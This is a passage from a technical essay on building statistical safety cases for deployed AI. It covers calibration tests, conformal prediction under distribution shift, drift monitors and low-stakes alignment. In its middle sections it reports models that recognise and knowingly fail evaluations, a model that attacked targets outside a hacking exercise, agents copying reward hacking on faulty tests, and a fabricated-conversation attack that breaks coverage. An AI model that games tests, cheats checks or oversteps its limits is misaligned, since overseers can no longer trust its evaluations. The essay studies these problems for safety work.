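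The expected error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 rounds with $N = 10$, and at most one percentage point after a million rounds with $N = 100$. A bound of one percentage point is still too coarse for rare harms, since a forecaster who says 0.1% when the frequency is 0.9% is within it.

The guarantee also depends on what the adversary can see. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual model, in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except the result of the randomisation. The adversary may know all past forecasts and outcomes, and even the odds with which the forecaster will choose between 40% and 50% in the next round, but must choose the outcome before learning which was chosen. An adversary who sees the forecast first can again use Dawid's construction to prevent calibration. An operator who relies on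 randomised forecasting should therefore hide each forecast from the adversary until the round is over.

### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

Calibration may be too easy a test. Dawid proposed a much harder one, in which the forecasts must match the frequencies on every subsequence that a computer program could select. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass this test must agree in the limit, and he suggested treating the agreed values as objective probabilities relative to the information used. This is probably the best argument that calibration can show knowledge. But the forecasts are only guaranteed to agree in the limit, and we can't tell from a finite log how far away the limit is.

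Foster and Vohra (2011) report in their survey *Calibration* that a randomising forecaster can pass this test too. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved this in 2003 for any countable collection of checks, which includes every check a computer could carry out. The survey contrasts calibration with merging, a stronger property that requires passing uncountably many checks. A calibrated forecaster who looks back from some distant date will find that the forecasts fit the past. A safety case needs merging, in which the probabilities come to match the truth, so that the forecasts of what happens after that date can be trusted too.

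Game theorists then asked whether any test could do better. Their results use two definitions. A test passes the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities passes with at least that probability, whatever process generates the outcomes. An uninformed forecaster can pass the test with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if some randomised strategy, chosen without knowledge of the process, passes with at least that probability on every sequence of outcomes.

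Ehud Lehrer proved an early result of this kind in 2001. His tester draws a calibration check at random, and the check selects rounds by the outcomes of earlier rounds. On every sequence, a single deterministic forecasting rule passes almost every check the tester might draw. Dawid's construction doesn't contradict this because it selects rounds by the forecast.

Sandroni's 2003 theorem covers every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with probability $1-\varepsilon$, an uninformed forecaster can pass it with the same probability. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the result to tests with no fixed deadline. The tester may wait as long as she likes before rejecting, but may use only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. An uninformed forecaster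 can then pass with probability $1-\varepsilon-\delta$, for any $\delta > 0$. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) allows the verdict to depend on the whole infinite record of forecasts and outcomes. The same conclusion holds for every Borel test, a class so broad that the only known exceptions require the axiom of choice.

So if a regulator designs a test that wrongly fails at most 5% of fully informed developers, a developer who knows nothing can pass it with a probability of about 95%. The reasoning is the same as Hart's. Any random plan an adversary might use to choose outcomes is a probability process. A forecaster who knew the plan could announce its probabilities and would pass, because the test is designed to pass forecasters who announce the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, or a stronger related theorem in Shmaya's case, then shows that a single forecasting strategy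 works against every plan.

These theorems prove that a strategy exists, but not that a developer could find it or run it. They also require that the forecaster knows the test, makes forecasts round by round, learns the outcomes and is the only one being tested. Keeping the test secret gives limited protection. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones, and that such a mixture of good tests is also a good test. Secrecy therefore helps an auditor only to the extent that the developer has difficulty guessing which tests the auditor might choose.

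### Sharpness and calibeating

Calibration alone ignores how well a forecaster separates dangerous rounds from safe ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure this with the Brier score, here in the version where lower is better. With $\bar e(f_t)$ for the frequency of the event among all rounds with the same forecast as round $t$, the score splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - f_t)^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(e_t - \bar e(f_t)\big)^2}_{\text{refinement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\bar e(f_t) - f_t\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}} .$$

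A forecaster in effect sorts rounds into bins and labels each bin with a probability. The calibration part is zero when every label matches the frequency of the event in its bin. The refinement part is low when the rounds within each bin have similar outcomes, which requires the forecaster to recognise something about those rounds.

Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, and three forecasters estimate the risk of an error in each round. The first gives 1% every time. The second gives 19% for 500 rounds, which contain 95 of the errors, and 0.05% for the rest. The third gives 50% for the same 500 rounds and 0.05% for the rest.

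| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 19% or 0.05% | almost 0 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 |
| 50% or 0.05% | 0.0048 | 0.0082 | 0.0130 |

The first two forecasters are equally well calibrated, but only the second would help an operator decide which drafts to send to a person. Their Brier scores differ only slightly because errors are so rare. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, falls by about half from the first forecaster to the second. The third forecaster has the worst Brier score even though it has as much information as the second.

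An outsider can repair that miscalibration with Foster and Hart's procedure, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event in all earlier rounds that had the same forecast. If about 19% of the past rounds labelled 50% ended in an error, the procedure announces about 19% for the next round with that label. Foster and Hart prove that this lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration part, apart from a term that shrinks to zero, on every sequence and against any adversary. They call this calibeating, because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the old ones' calibration score. A more elaborate, randomised version also guarantees that the new forecasts are calibrated, and other versions calibeat several forecasters at once.

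Dawid's forecaster could not recalibrate his own forecasts without becoming incoherent, but a regulator, or anyone else, can recalibrate them afterwards with a spreadsheet. The developer's own contribution is therefore how well its forecasts sort cases by risk. Foster and Hart conclude that we should judge experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

The best possible Brier score depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so nobody knows what a good score would be. For a fair coin, for example, no forecaster can reliably get below 0.25. In their survey, Foster and Vohra make the same point about logarithmic scores. We can therefore use such scores to rank two forecasters, but not to certify one on its own.

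### Rival forecasters and other ways out

Ranking forecasters may be enough if one of them is well informed. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts by the others. In the table, the second forecaster gave 19% for 500 rounds in which the first gave 1%. The first forecaster's figure implied five errors, but there were 95, so the first forecaster fails the check. An uninformed forecaster can't prepare for this check without knowing what the rivals will say. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple comparison of two experts' track records identifies the informed one within a fixed number of rounds. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if a test is meant to select an expert who knows the truth, and none of them does, they can all pass with false forecasts, even without coordinating. A regulator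 therefore needs some reason to believe that at least one forecaster knows the risk, such as an outside evaluator having its own access to the system.

Another option is to require the developer to submit its entire theory at the start, including what it would forecast after every possible history. Even 20 rounds would require more than a million forecasts, though the developer could submit them as a program. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that uninformed forecasters cannot reliably pass. They also have a related test that rejects within finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that rejection can take extremely long and that the time depends on the forecaster.

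A regulator could also admit only certain theories. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein require theories under which a forecaster can learn the process from data and eventually learns enough that new evidence hardly changes predictions about the distant future. The forecaster has to name a date by which this will have happened. An informed forecaster passes their test, while an uninformed one restricted to such theories can't be sure of passing. However, the test may reject a correct theory outside this class, and the correct theory is plausibly outside it when attackers keep inventing new methods.

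Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that relies on limits to computation. Its outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run, but an uninformed forecaster could pass it only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which no known method can do on an ordinary computer. A filter's error log doesn't contain factoring problems, so the result doesn't give an operator a practical test. But it shows that an uninformed forecaster may need far more computing power than the tester, and Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a vastly complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

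### Outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists have recently given calibration a more modest interpretation, based on outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2021. It requires that a specified set of observers cannot tell the real outcomes from simulated ones drawn with the forecast probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys calibration from this angle.

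Perdomo and Recht prove a version for forecasts that correct past errors. Let $x_t$ be what the forecaster knows about round $t$, and let $g(x_t, f_t, e_t)$ be a quantity that an observer cares about, such as the cost of an error. The forecaster keeps track of a list of features $\Phi(x,f)$, such as the type of request. If the difference an error makes, $g(x,f,1) - g(x,f,0)$, is a weighted sum of these features with weights $v$, then

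$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, f_t, e_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E\big[g(x_t, f_t, \tilde e_t)\big]\right| \le \frac{C\,\|v\|}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Here $\tilde e_t$ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability $f_t$, $\|v\|$ is the length of the vector of weights, and $C$ is the largest length the feature vector can have. Suppose the features record each round's request type, and a harmful medical answer has a loss of 50. With $C = 1$, after a million rounds the average loss per round implied by the forecasts is within 0.05 of the actual average.

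This guarantee is useful for budgeting, and an operator gets it without modelling the users. But it holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast, so it isn't evidence that the forecaster anticipated anything. An observer who looks at something outside the list, such as whether a prompt came from a forum where a new jailbreak is circulating, may easily tell the real log from the simulated one. The forecasts can contain knowledge about such prompts only through the choice of features.

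### What a regulator can infer

A badly calibrated record is informative because calibration is easy to achieve with feedback. A developer that receives feedback and is still far off after many rounds has probably misunderstood its system or not looked at its record. Foster and Vohra's survey quotes an example of bad calibration from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

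How much a good calibration record tells a regulator depends on how the developer produced it. If the developer adjusted its forecasts after each outcome, good calibration may show only that the adjustment worked. The regulator should then set the calibration part aside and check how well the forecasts separated risky rounds from safe ones, compared with a constant forecast and an outside evaluator's forecasts. Separating rounds as the second forecaster in the table did is evidence of knowledge about those 10,000 rounds, whether or not the labels were right.

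Forecasts fixed in advance are better evidence that the developer knows the risk. Suppose that before the period begins, the developer deposits with the regulator a rule that assigns a risk to each request from its content, and can't change the rule as errors come in. The randomising strategies then don't work, because they depend on feedback. If the rule had picked its 500 high-risk rounds at random, about five of them would have ended in an error, and a count of 95 would be practically impossible. The match between the 19% forecast and the 19% observed is then also evidence of knowledge, since nobody could adjust the labels during the period.

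Freezing the rule can also make an honest developer look badly calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback on all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one without feedback expects this only under a further condition. If there is a 1% chance that a jailbreak will open the filter completely, a developer might correctly put the risk in each of the next 10,000 rounds at 1%. The error frequency will then be close to 0% or close to 100%, and neither matches the forecast. A regulator who sees no errors in this case has learned very little about whether the 1% was right.

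Two other problems can make a frozen forecast worthless. A developer could deposit 50 rules that announce constant risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 5%, and later show the regulator whichever one fitted the results, so it should have to name a single rule beforehand. The developer also controls the filter. If the developer forecasts 1% throughout and lets the update rule move the threshold until 1% of rounds end in an error, the forecast comes true without anyone having estimated a risk. The regulator should ask for a record from a period when the filter was frozen too, or at least for a log of every change to it.

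Because attackers adapt, no operator will want to leave its forecasts or its filter unchanged for long. A workable compromise is to let the developer revise its forecasting rule once a quarter, with the filter fixed between revisions. The rule can then keep up with slow changes, but the developer gets very few chances to correct its record by feedback alone. Hart's bound requires 1,000 rounds of feedback for an average error of ten percentage points, which would take 250 years at one revision per quarter.

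## Do future cases resemble the tested ones?

A developer who relies on split conformal prediction or conformal risk control has to argue that the test cases and the cases in real use are exchangeable. This may not hold because the model may recognise tests, some users search for inputs that make it fail, the mix of requests changes, and developers replace models every few months. Many copies of one model may also influence one another.

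### Models that recognise tests

Before release, a developer has to calibrate a safeguard on test cases. If the model can tell that a case is a test and behaves better for that reason, the tests understate the risk. Let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, and $q$ its error rate when it takes a case to be real. In the worst case, it makes no errors in the tests it recognises, so that

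$$\text{error rate in tests} = (1-r)\,q .$$

A measured error rate of 0.2% then means 0.4% in real use if the model recognises half of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 99% of them. Running more tests of the same kind makes the measured rate more precise but does not help estimate $r$, the share of tests the model recognises.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were evaluations. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The benchmark measures whether models can recognize evaluations when asked, not whether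 they consider the question on their own or act on the answer.

AI models often consider whether they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Written reasoning also misses some cases. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers translated the model's internal activity into text and found conversations that the model treated as tests without mentioning it.

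How much this changes behaviour is less clear. In some of Anthropic's examples the model behaved well, and in others it took the scenario to be fake and knowingly failed the test. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 samples the model attacked targets outside the exercise. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the risk. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely separate tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Tests can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and nobody can yet correct for this with a fixed factor.

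A better remedy is to build the tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had the new model write that turn while another model simulated the tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced this suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. According to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.2, found replays even harder to spot. It labelled 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations,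 compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests. Replays are thus much closer to real use than ordinary benchmarks, at least for the population they come from, but OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from its customers'.

### Attackers, new uses and new models

An attacker chooses requests deliberately rather than at random. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets for multiple-choice questions using the averaged answers of four open-weight models. Their attacker inserts a fabricated conversation in which other AI models all give the same wrong answer. The attacker can find the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident, without an answer key, by first asking the questions without the conversation. The attack lowered coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell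 only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Attackers can also try again. In one of OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success within about 330 attempts, and one who learns from each failure may need fewer. OpenAI therefore runs a separate jailbreak test with adaptive attackers, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. That result is closer to what a safety case must show than the share of individual attempts resisted.

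Ordinary users change too, though this doesn't always reduce coverage. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on forecasting the cost of AI agents, calibrated its bounds on short conversations and applied them to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the bounds were wider than necessary. An adaptive rule of the kind Gibbs and Candès introduced brought coverage back to 90.0%.

Evidence collected on one model does not carry over to its replacement. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. An operator would have had to review about 36,000 rounds a day between the first and last of these dates to collect the three million clean rounds needed for an upper bound of one in a million. A newer model may also be less safe in some respects. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than its predecessor overall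 but more for searching for credentials, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit.

Old calibration data do not guarantee performance on a new distribution or model either. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied filters that remove false claims from a language model's answers. When the calibration data came from a different distribution, the filters frequently missed their targets on all three datasets. Even switching the underlying model on the same dataset can break exchangeability, so the paper recommends collecting calibration data with the models the developer will deploy. Anthropic has the same difficulty when it seeds its audits with real sessions, because one model's transcripts are not typical of the next model's.

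### Copies that influence one another

Developers now deploy agents in teams that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat on the tests. Each of the 12 networks had 256 agents, including one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that stayed honest. Every agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

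Some of that difference could come from the problems, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both cheaters and cheating neighbours. But Vaid also varied the exposure directly, and adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest team record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for the networks and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

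Where cheating does spread, calculations that treat agents as independent trials understate how much testing is needed. Suppose that 1% of agents cheat on average. If they cheat independently, 299 agents without a cheat are enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Suppose instead that cheating comes in outbreaks, which affect one network in 30 and lead 30% of its agents to cheat. The average is still 1%, but because most networks have no cheats, reaching the same confidence takes 89 clean networks of 256 agents each, or 22,784 agents.

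A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that $n$ agents are worth when any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} .$$

In the outbreak example $\rho$ is about 0.29, so a network of 256 agents provides as much information about the average rate as 3.4 independent agents would. Enlarging the network barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

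Dependence by itself doesn't violate exchangeability. If we shuffle the agents of one network, they are exchangeable however strongly they influence each other, and the marginal guarantee holds for one more agent from the same network. But results that assume independence no longer hold, including the training-conditional guarantee, the ordinary rule of three and the simpler Bayesian assessments. Agents in a different network are not exchangeable with the calibration agents, because the calibration agents share a history that the new ones lack. A developer can solve this by counting each network as a single case. Vaid's networks would then count as 12 cases instead of 3,072, too few for any conformal method to give an informative result for an error rate below 1/13, or 7.7%.

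Using several different models does not guarantee independence either. In Hu and Su's experiment, on the questions most open to attack, the average of the four models lost more coverage than three of the four did individually. All four were given the same fabricated conversation, which pushed them in the same direction.

### How much coverage safeguards lose

Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with made-up numbers. Calibration produces a rule that keeps in the prediction set every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.42. Answering alone, the model gives the correct answer 0.55, so the set includes it. After the fabricated conversation, the correct answer gets 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, fabricated conversations lowered coverage from 90% to 74%. In one run, 19.8% of cases lost coverage and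 3.2% gained it, for a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

The attack also weakens the fallback. Hu and Su tested a published policy under which the system acts on its own if the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. On questions where the conversation had turned the system's top answer from right to wrong, the averaged system acted on the wrong answer without asking anyone in 12.1% of cases. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested, did so in 71.4%.

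*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme loss, for agents that classify network traffic. Two models calibrated on one dataset still labeled 77–78% of the traffic in another correctly, but their prediction sets never contained the right label. An operator could not have detected this failure from accuracy. The models' confidence had been very high on the original data, so calibration set a strict threshold that even their correct answers on the new data did not meet.

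| System | Calibrated on | Used on | Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering models | Answers given alone | Answers after a fabricated conversation | 90% | 74% |
| Average of the same models | Answers given alone | The least confident 10% of questions, under attack | 90% | 52% |
| Two network-security models | One traffic dataset | Another traffic dataset | 90% | 0% |
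| Cost forecasts for agents | Short conversations | Long conversations | 90% | 98.8% |

Milder changes do less damage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of subgroups in a hallucination-detection task and found that the standard method stayed close to its target on average, although its results varied more than those of a method designed for such changes. The damage therefore depends on the change, and a developer cannot determine its size from the calibration data.

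### Correcting for a known change

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose attacks make up 1% of the calibration cases, and news of a jailbreak raises their share of real requests to 10%. The operator then counts each attack ten times and every other case 0.91 times. In general, an input's weight is its probability now divided by its probability during calibration. With exact weights, the marginal guarantee holds again if the same input still leads to an error as often as before.

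But of 1,000 calibration cases, only ten would be attacks, and those ten would carry a tenth of the total weight. A kind of attack that never occurred during calibration cannot receive any weight. For free text, the operator also has to estimate the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from how similar prompts are in meaning, and achieves better coverage than the standard method when the subject changes within MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

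Reweighting does not help against Hu and Su's attack, because the questions are the same as during calibration, so every weight is 1. Treating the fabricated conversation as part of the input would not help either, because no calibration case contained one.

For unknown changes, Barber and co-authors derived a bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). It uses the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of cases, and let $Z^{i}$ be the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The operator chooses weights $\tilde w_i$ in advance, which together with a share for the new case add up to 1. Then

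$$P(\text{error}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^{i}) .$$

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the sum is zero. If the cases are independent but their distribution drifts over time, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per round. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases and a 10% target, the bound is 20%. If each case instead counts 1% less than the one after it, the bound improves to 12%, because recent cases resemble the next one more closely. But this weighting also makes the effective number of cases much smaller, so the method cannot give an informative result for a target below about 1%. Neither weighting helps against a sudden jailbreak, because every calibration case is then equally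 out of date.

To use the bound, a safety case needs an upper limit on the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance impractical unless the densities of both distributions are available. A classifier can supply only a lower limit. An AUROC of $A$ implies a distance of at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$, which is 0.53 for the best score in Li and colleagues' benchmark. If a developer calibrated on those evaluations with a 10% target error rate and then deployed to those real users, the upper bound on the error rate based on whole transcripts would be at least 63%. A low AUROC would not establish an upper limit on the distance, since a better classifier might still separate the two groups.

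The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller, because only scores that cross the threshold affect it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gives an example in which the older bound cannot guarantee 90% coverage at all, while the new one does for large samples. But the operator needs labelled cases from the new conditions to estimate this distance between the scores, and could recalibrate on those cases instead.

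### Betting against exchangeability

An operator can test exchangeability while the system runs. Vovk's conformal test martingales track the capital of a hypothetical bettor who bets on where each new score will rank among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable and the method breaks ties at random, the new score is equally likely to fall in the top or bottom half, whatever the earlier ranks were. The bettor might gain 50% of the capital when the assistant's new harm score falls in the top half, and lose 50% otherwise. If the operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

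Suppose that, after a long quiet period, a jailbreak pushes 80% of new harm scores into the top half. If a bettor starts at that moment, their capital typically passes 100 after about 25 rounds. If the jailbreak pushes only 55% of scores into the top half, the same bet loses money and the alarm will probably never sound. Staking 10% of the capital instead would trigger the alarm, but only after about 900 rounds. In either case, a bettor who lost money during the quiet period needs longer.

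These tests also react to harmless changes, such as a wave of poetry requests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes an alarm that sounds only when the risk itself has risen significantly, however often the operator checks. *WATCH* (Prinster and co-authors, 2025) combines betting with reweighting to adapt to mild changes in the mix of inputs and raise an alarm for other changes. The method can also help the operator tell whether the right answers for given inputs have changed or the inputs have moved outside the range of the calibration data.

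All of these methods control the rate of false alarms, but how soon a true alarm comes depends on the change in risk and on the quantity being tracked. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for one such method that the expected delay grows as the increase in risk gets smaller. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average risk over all rounds since deployment. If the assistant's risk jumps from 1% to 10% after 100,000 rounds, this average takes about 5,900 further rounds to reach 1.5%, and about 590 of those rounds end in an error.

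An alarm is therefore good evidence that the assumption has failed, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it holds, and can be no evidence that it will hold tomorrow. Suppose two worlds are identical up to today, but requests stay exchangeable in one while a new jailbreak appears tomorrow in the other. Every monitor is equally likely to have been silent until now in both worlds, so its silence can't show which one we are in.

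A lack of alerts can show that harmful changes have been rare. If a monitor would have caught every such change and has reported none in 300 days, the rule of three gives a rate below about 1% per day with 95% confidence. At 1% per day, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one harmful change in the next 30 days. The calculation also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, which a developer who releases a new model next week has good reason to doubt.

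## Is an average enough when one failure is catastrophic?

Even if future cases resemble the tested ones, most of the guarantees discussed so far limit only an average. An operator who knows that about 1% of rounds will end in an error still doesn't know how severe those errors will be. Whether the average is enough depends on how much damage a few errors can do before somebody corrects the system.

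### Low-stakes alignment

In a blog post, *low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the case where an average is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The developer can then train on the decisions that come up in practice instead of anticipating them. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much harm in total.

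In the formal version, $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and is aligned from then on, meaning that it acts as people intend. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes an aligned system from round $t+1$, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. When we add up the losses in each round, the middle terms therefore cancel:

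$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is the total value lost compared with a system that was aligned throughout. Online learning methods can keep sums like the one on the left small. Christiano aims for a total loss of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the most value that one decision can lose and $k$ is the number of rounds before the system has learned from a given round.

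If a decision can cost at most $1 and $k$ is 100, this comes to about 10 cents per decision over a million rounds and 1 cent over 100 million, ignoring constants. If a decision can cost a billion dollars, the same formula still allows a loss of $10 million per decision after 100 million rounds.

The argument requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. It also requires feedback that measures the true value of decisions, which Christiano considers the main difficulty. Some consequences become clear only years later, so he would settle for matching an aligned system in expectation rather than on every sequence. The bound has been proved only for convex losses, which have no poor local solutions for training to get stuck in, and neural network losses are not convex. Christiano answers that imperfect training should hurt aligned and unaligned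 models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find.

One reader objected in a comment on the post that this model may be worse than whatever people would otherwise use, such as human staff. The objection is a good one for a safety case, because the developer could also choose not to deploy. Another reader pointed out that the feedback now has to generalise, since reviewers must judge every new kind of output correctly, and wondered whether the assumption might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano had written in a different exchange that the assumption describes the problem to be solved, so a method that creates high stakes still has to deal with them.

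Christiano also acknowledges that even if safeguards force every big change to happen in small steps, the situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands. A research note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, considers a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. By Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps cause almost no loss, because an aligned system would never take the last one. The whole loss therefore falls on the hundredth step, which makes the setting high-stakes. The note suggests counting each precondition as a harm in its own right. If each one carries a hundredth of the total loss, no single step is decisive, but reviewers then have to recognise the preconditions in advance.

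### The same error rate with different harm

A limit on the number of errors does not restrict which cases fail. The two records below have the same error rate, and both are within the adjustable filter's limit of 121 errors in 10,000 rounds.

| Errors in 10,000 rounds | Error rate | Total harm | Average harm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty answers that cost $1,000 each | 1% | $100,000 | $10 |
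| 99 such answers and one release that costs $1 billion | 1% | $1,000,099,000 | about $100,000 |

An obvious remedy is to weight errors by harm. Let $h_t$ be the harm in round $t$ and $H$ the largest harm possible in one round. If the operator uses $h_t/H$ in the filter's update rule in place of $e_t$, with a step size of 0.05 as before, then in any $m$ rounds

$$\sum h_t \le \alpha H m + 21 H .$$

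With $H$ at $1 billion and a target of $10 per round, the first term is $100,000 over 10,000 rounds, but the second is $21 billion. A $1,000 error also now tightens the filter only about a millionth as much as the worst possible error would. Conformal risk control has a similar problem. With 1,000 calibration cases and a largest possible loss of $1 billion, it cannot guarantee an expected loss below about $1 million per case without closing the filter.

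If $H$ is unknown, the data put no limit on the expected harm. A clean log of 10,000 rounds is compatible with an average risk of almost 0.03% per round. At that risk, a harm costing $1 billion adds about $300,000 to the expected harm per round, and one costing $1 trillion adds about $300 million. The developer therefore has to establish $H$ by other means. A hard spending limit of $500 per task establishes it for the direct financial losses from a purchasing agent. It is much harder to name a limit for the damage somebody could do with instructions for a biological weapon.

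### Failures that end the sequence

Long-run guarantees rely on good rounds after an error to restore the average. Some failures end the sequence by destroying the operator or the society in which the system operates. If the first error comes in round 10,000 and is a failure of this kind, the final error frequency is 0.01%, far below a 1% target, and the pathwise bound holds despite the catastrophe. Christiano's bound also becomes uninformative, because $\rho$ is then everything at stake.

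For such failures, the operator needs to know the probability of getting through the whole period without one. If rounds are independent and each carries the same one-in-a-million risk, a service that runs a million rounds a day has only a 37% chance of getting through the first day. For a 95% chance of getting through a year, the risk per round must be below about one in seven billion.

### The testing burden

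Testing directly for such rates takes a very large number of trials. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ independent trials without a failure. The table also shows how many trials the developer needs if the test plan allows one failure.

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time to review the clean trials at one minute each |
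|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 5 hours |
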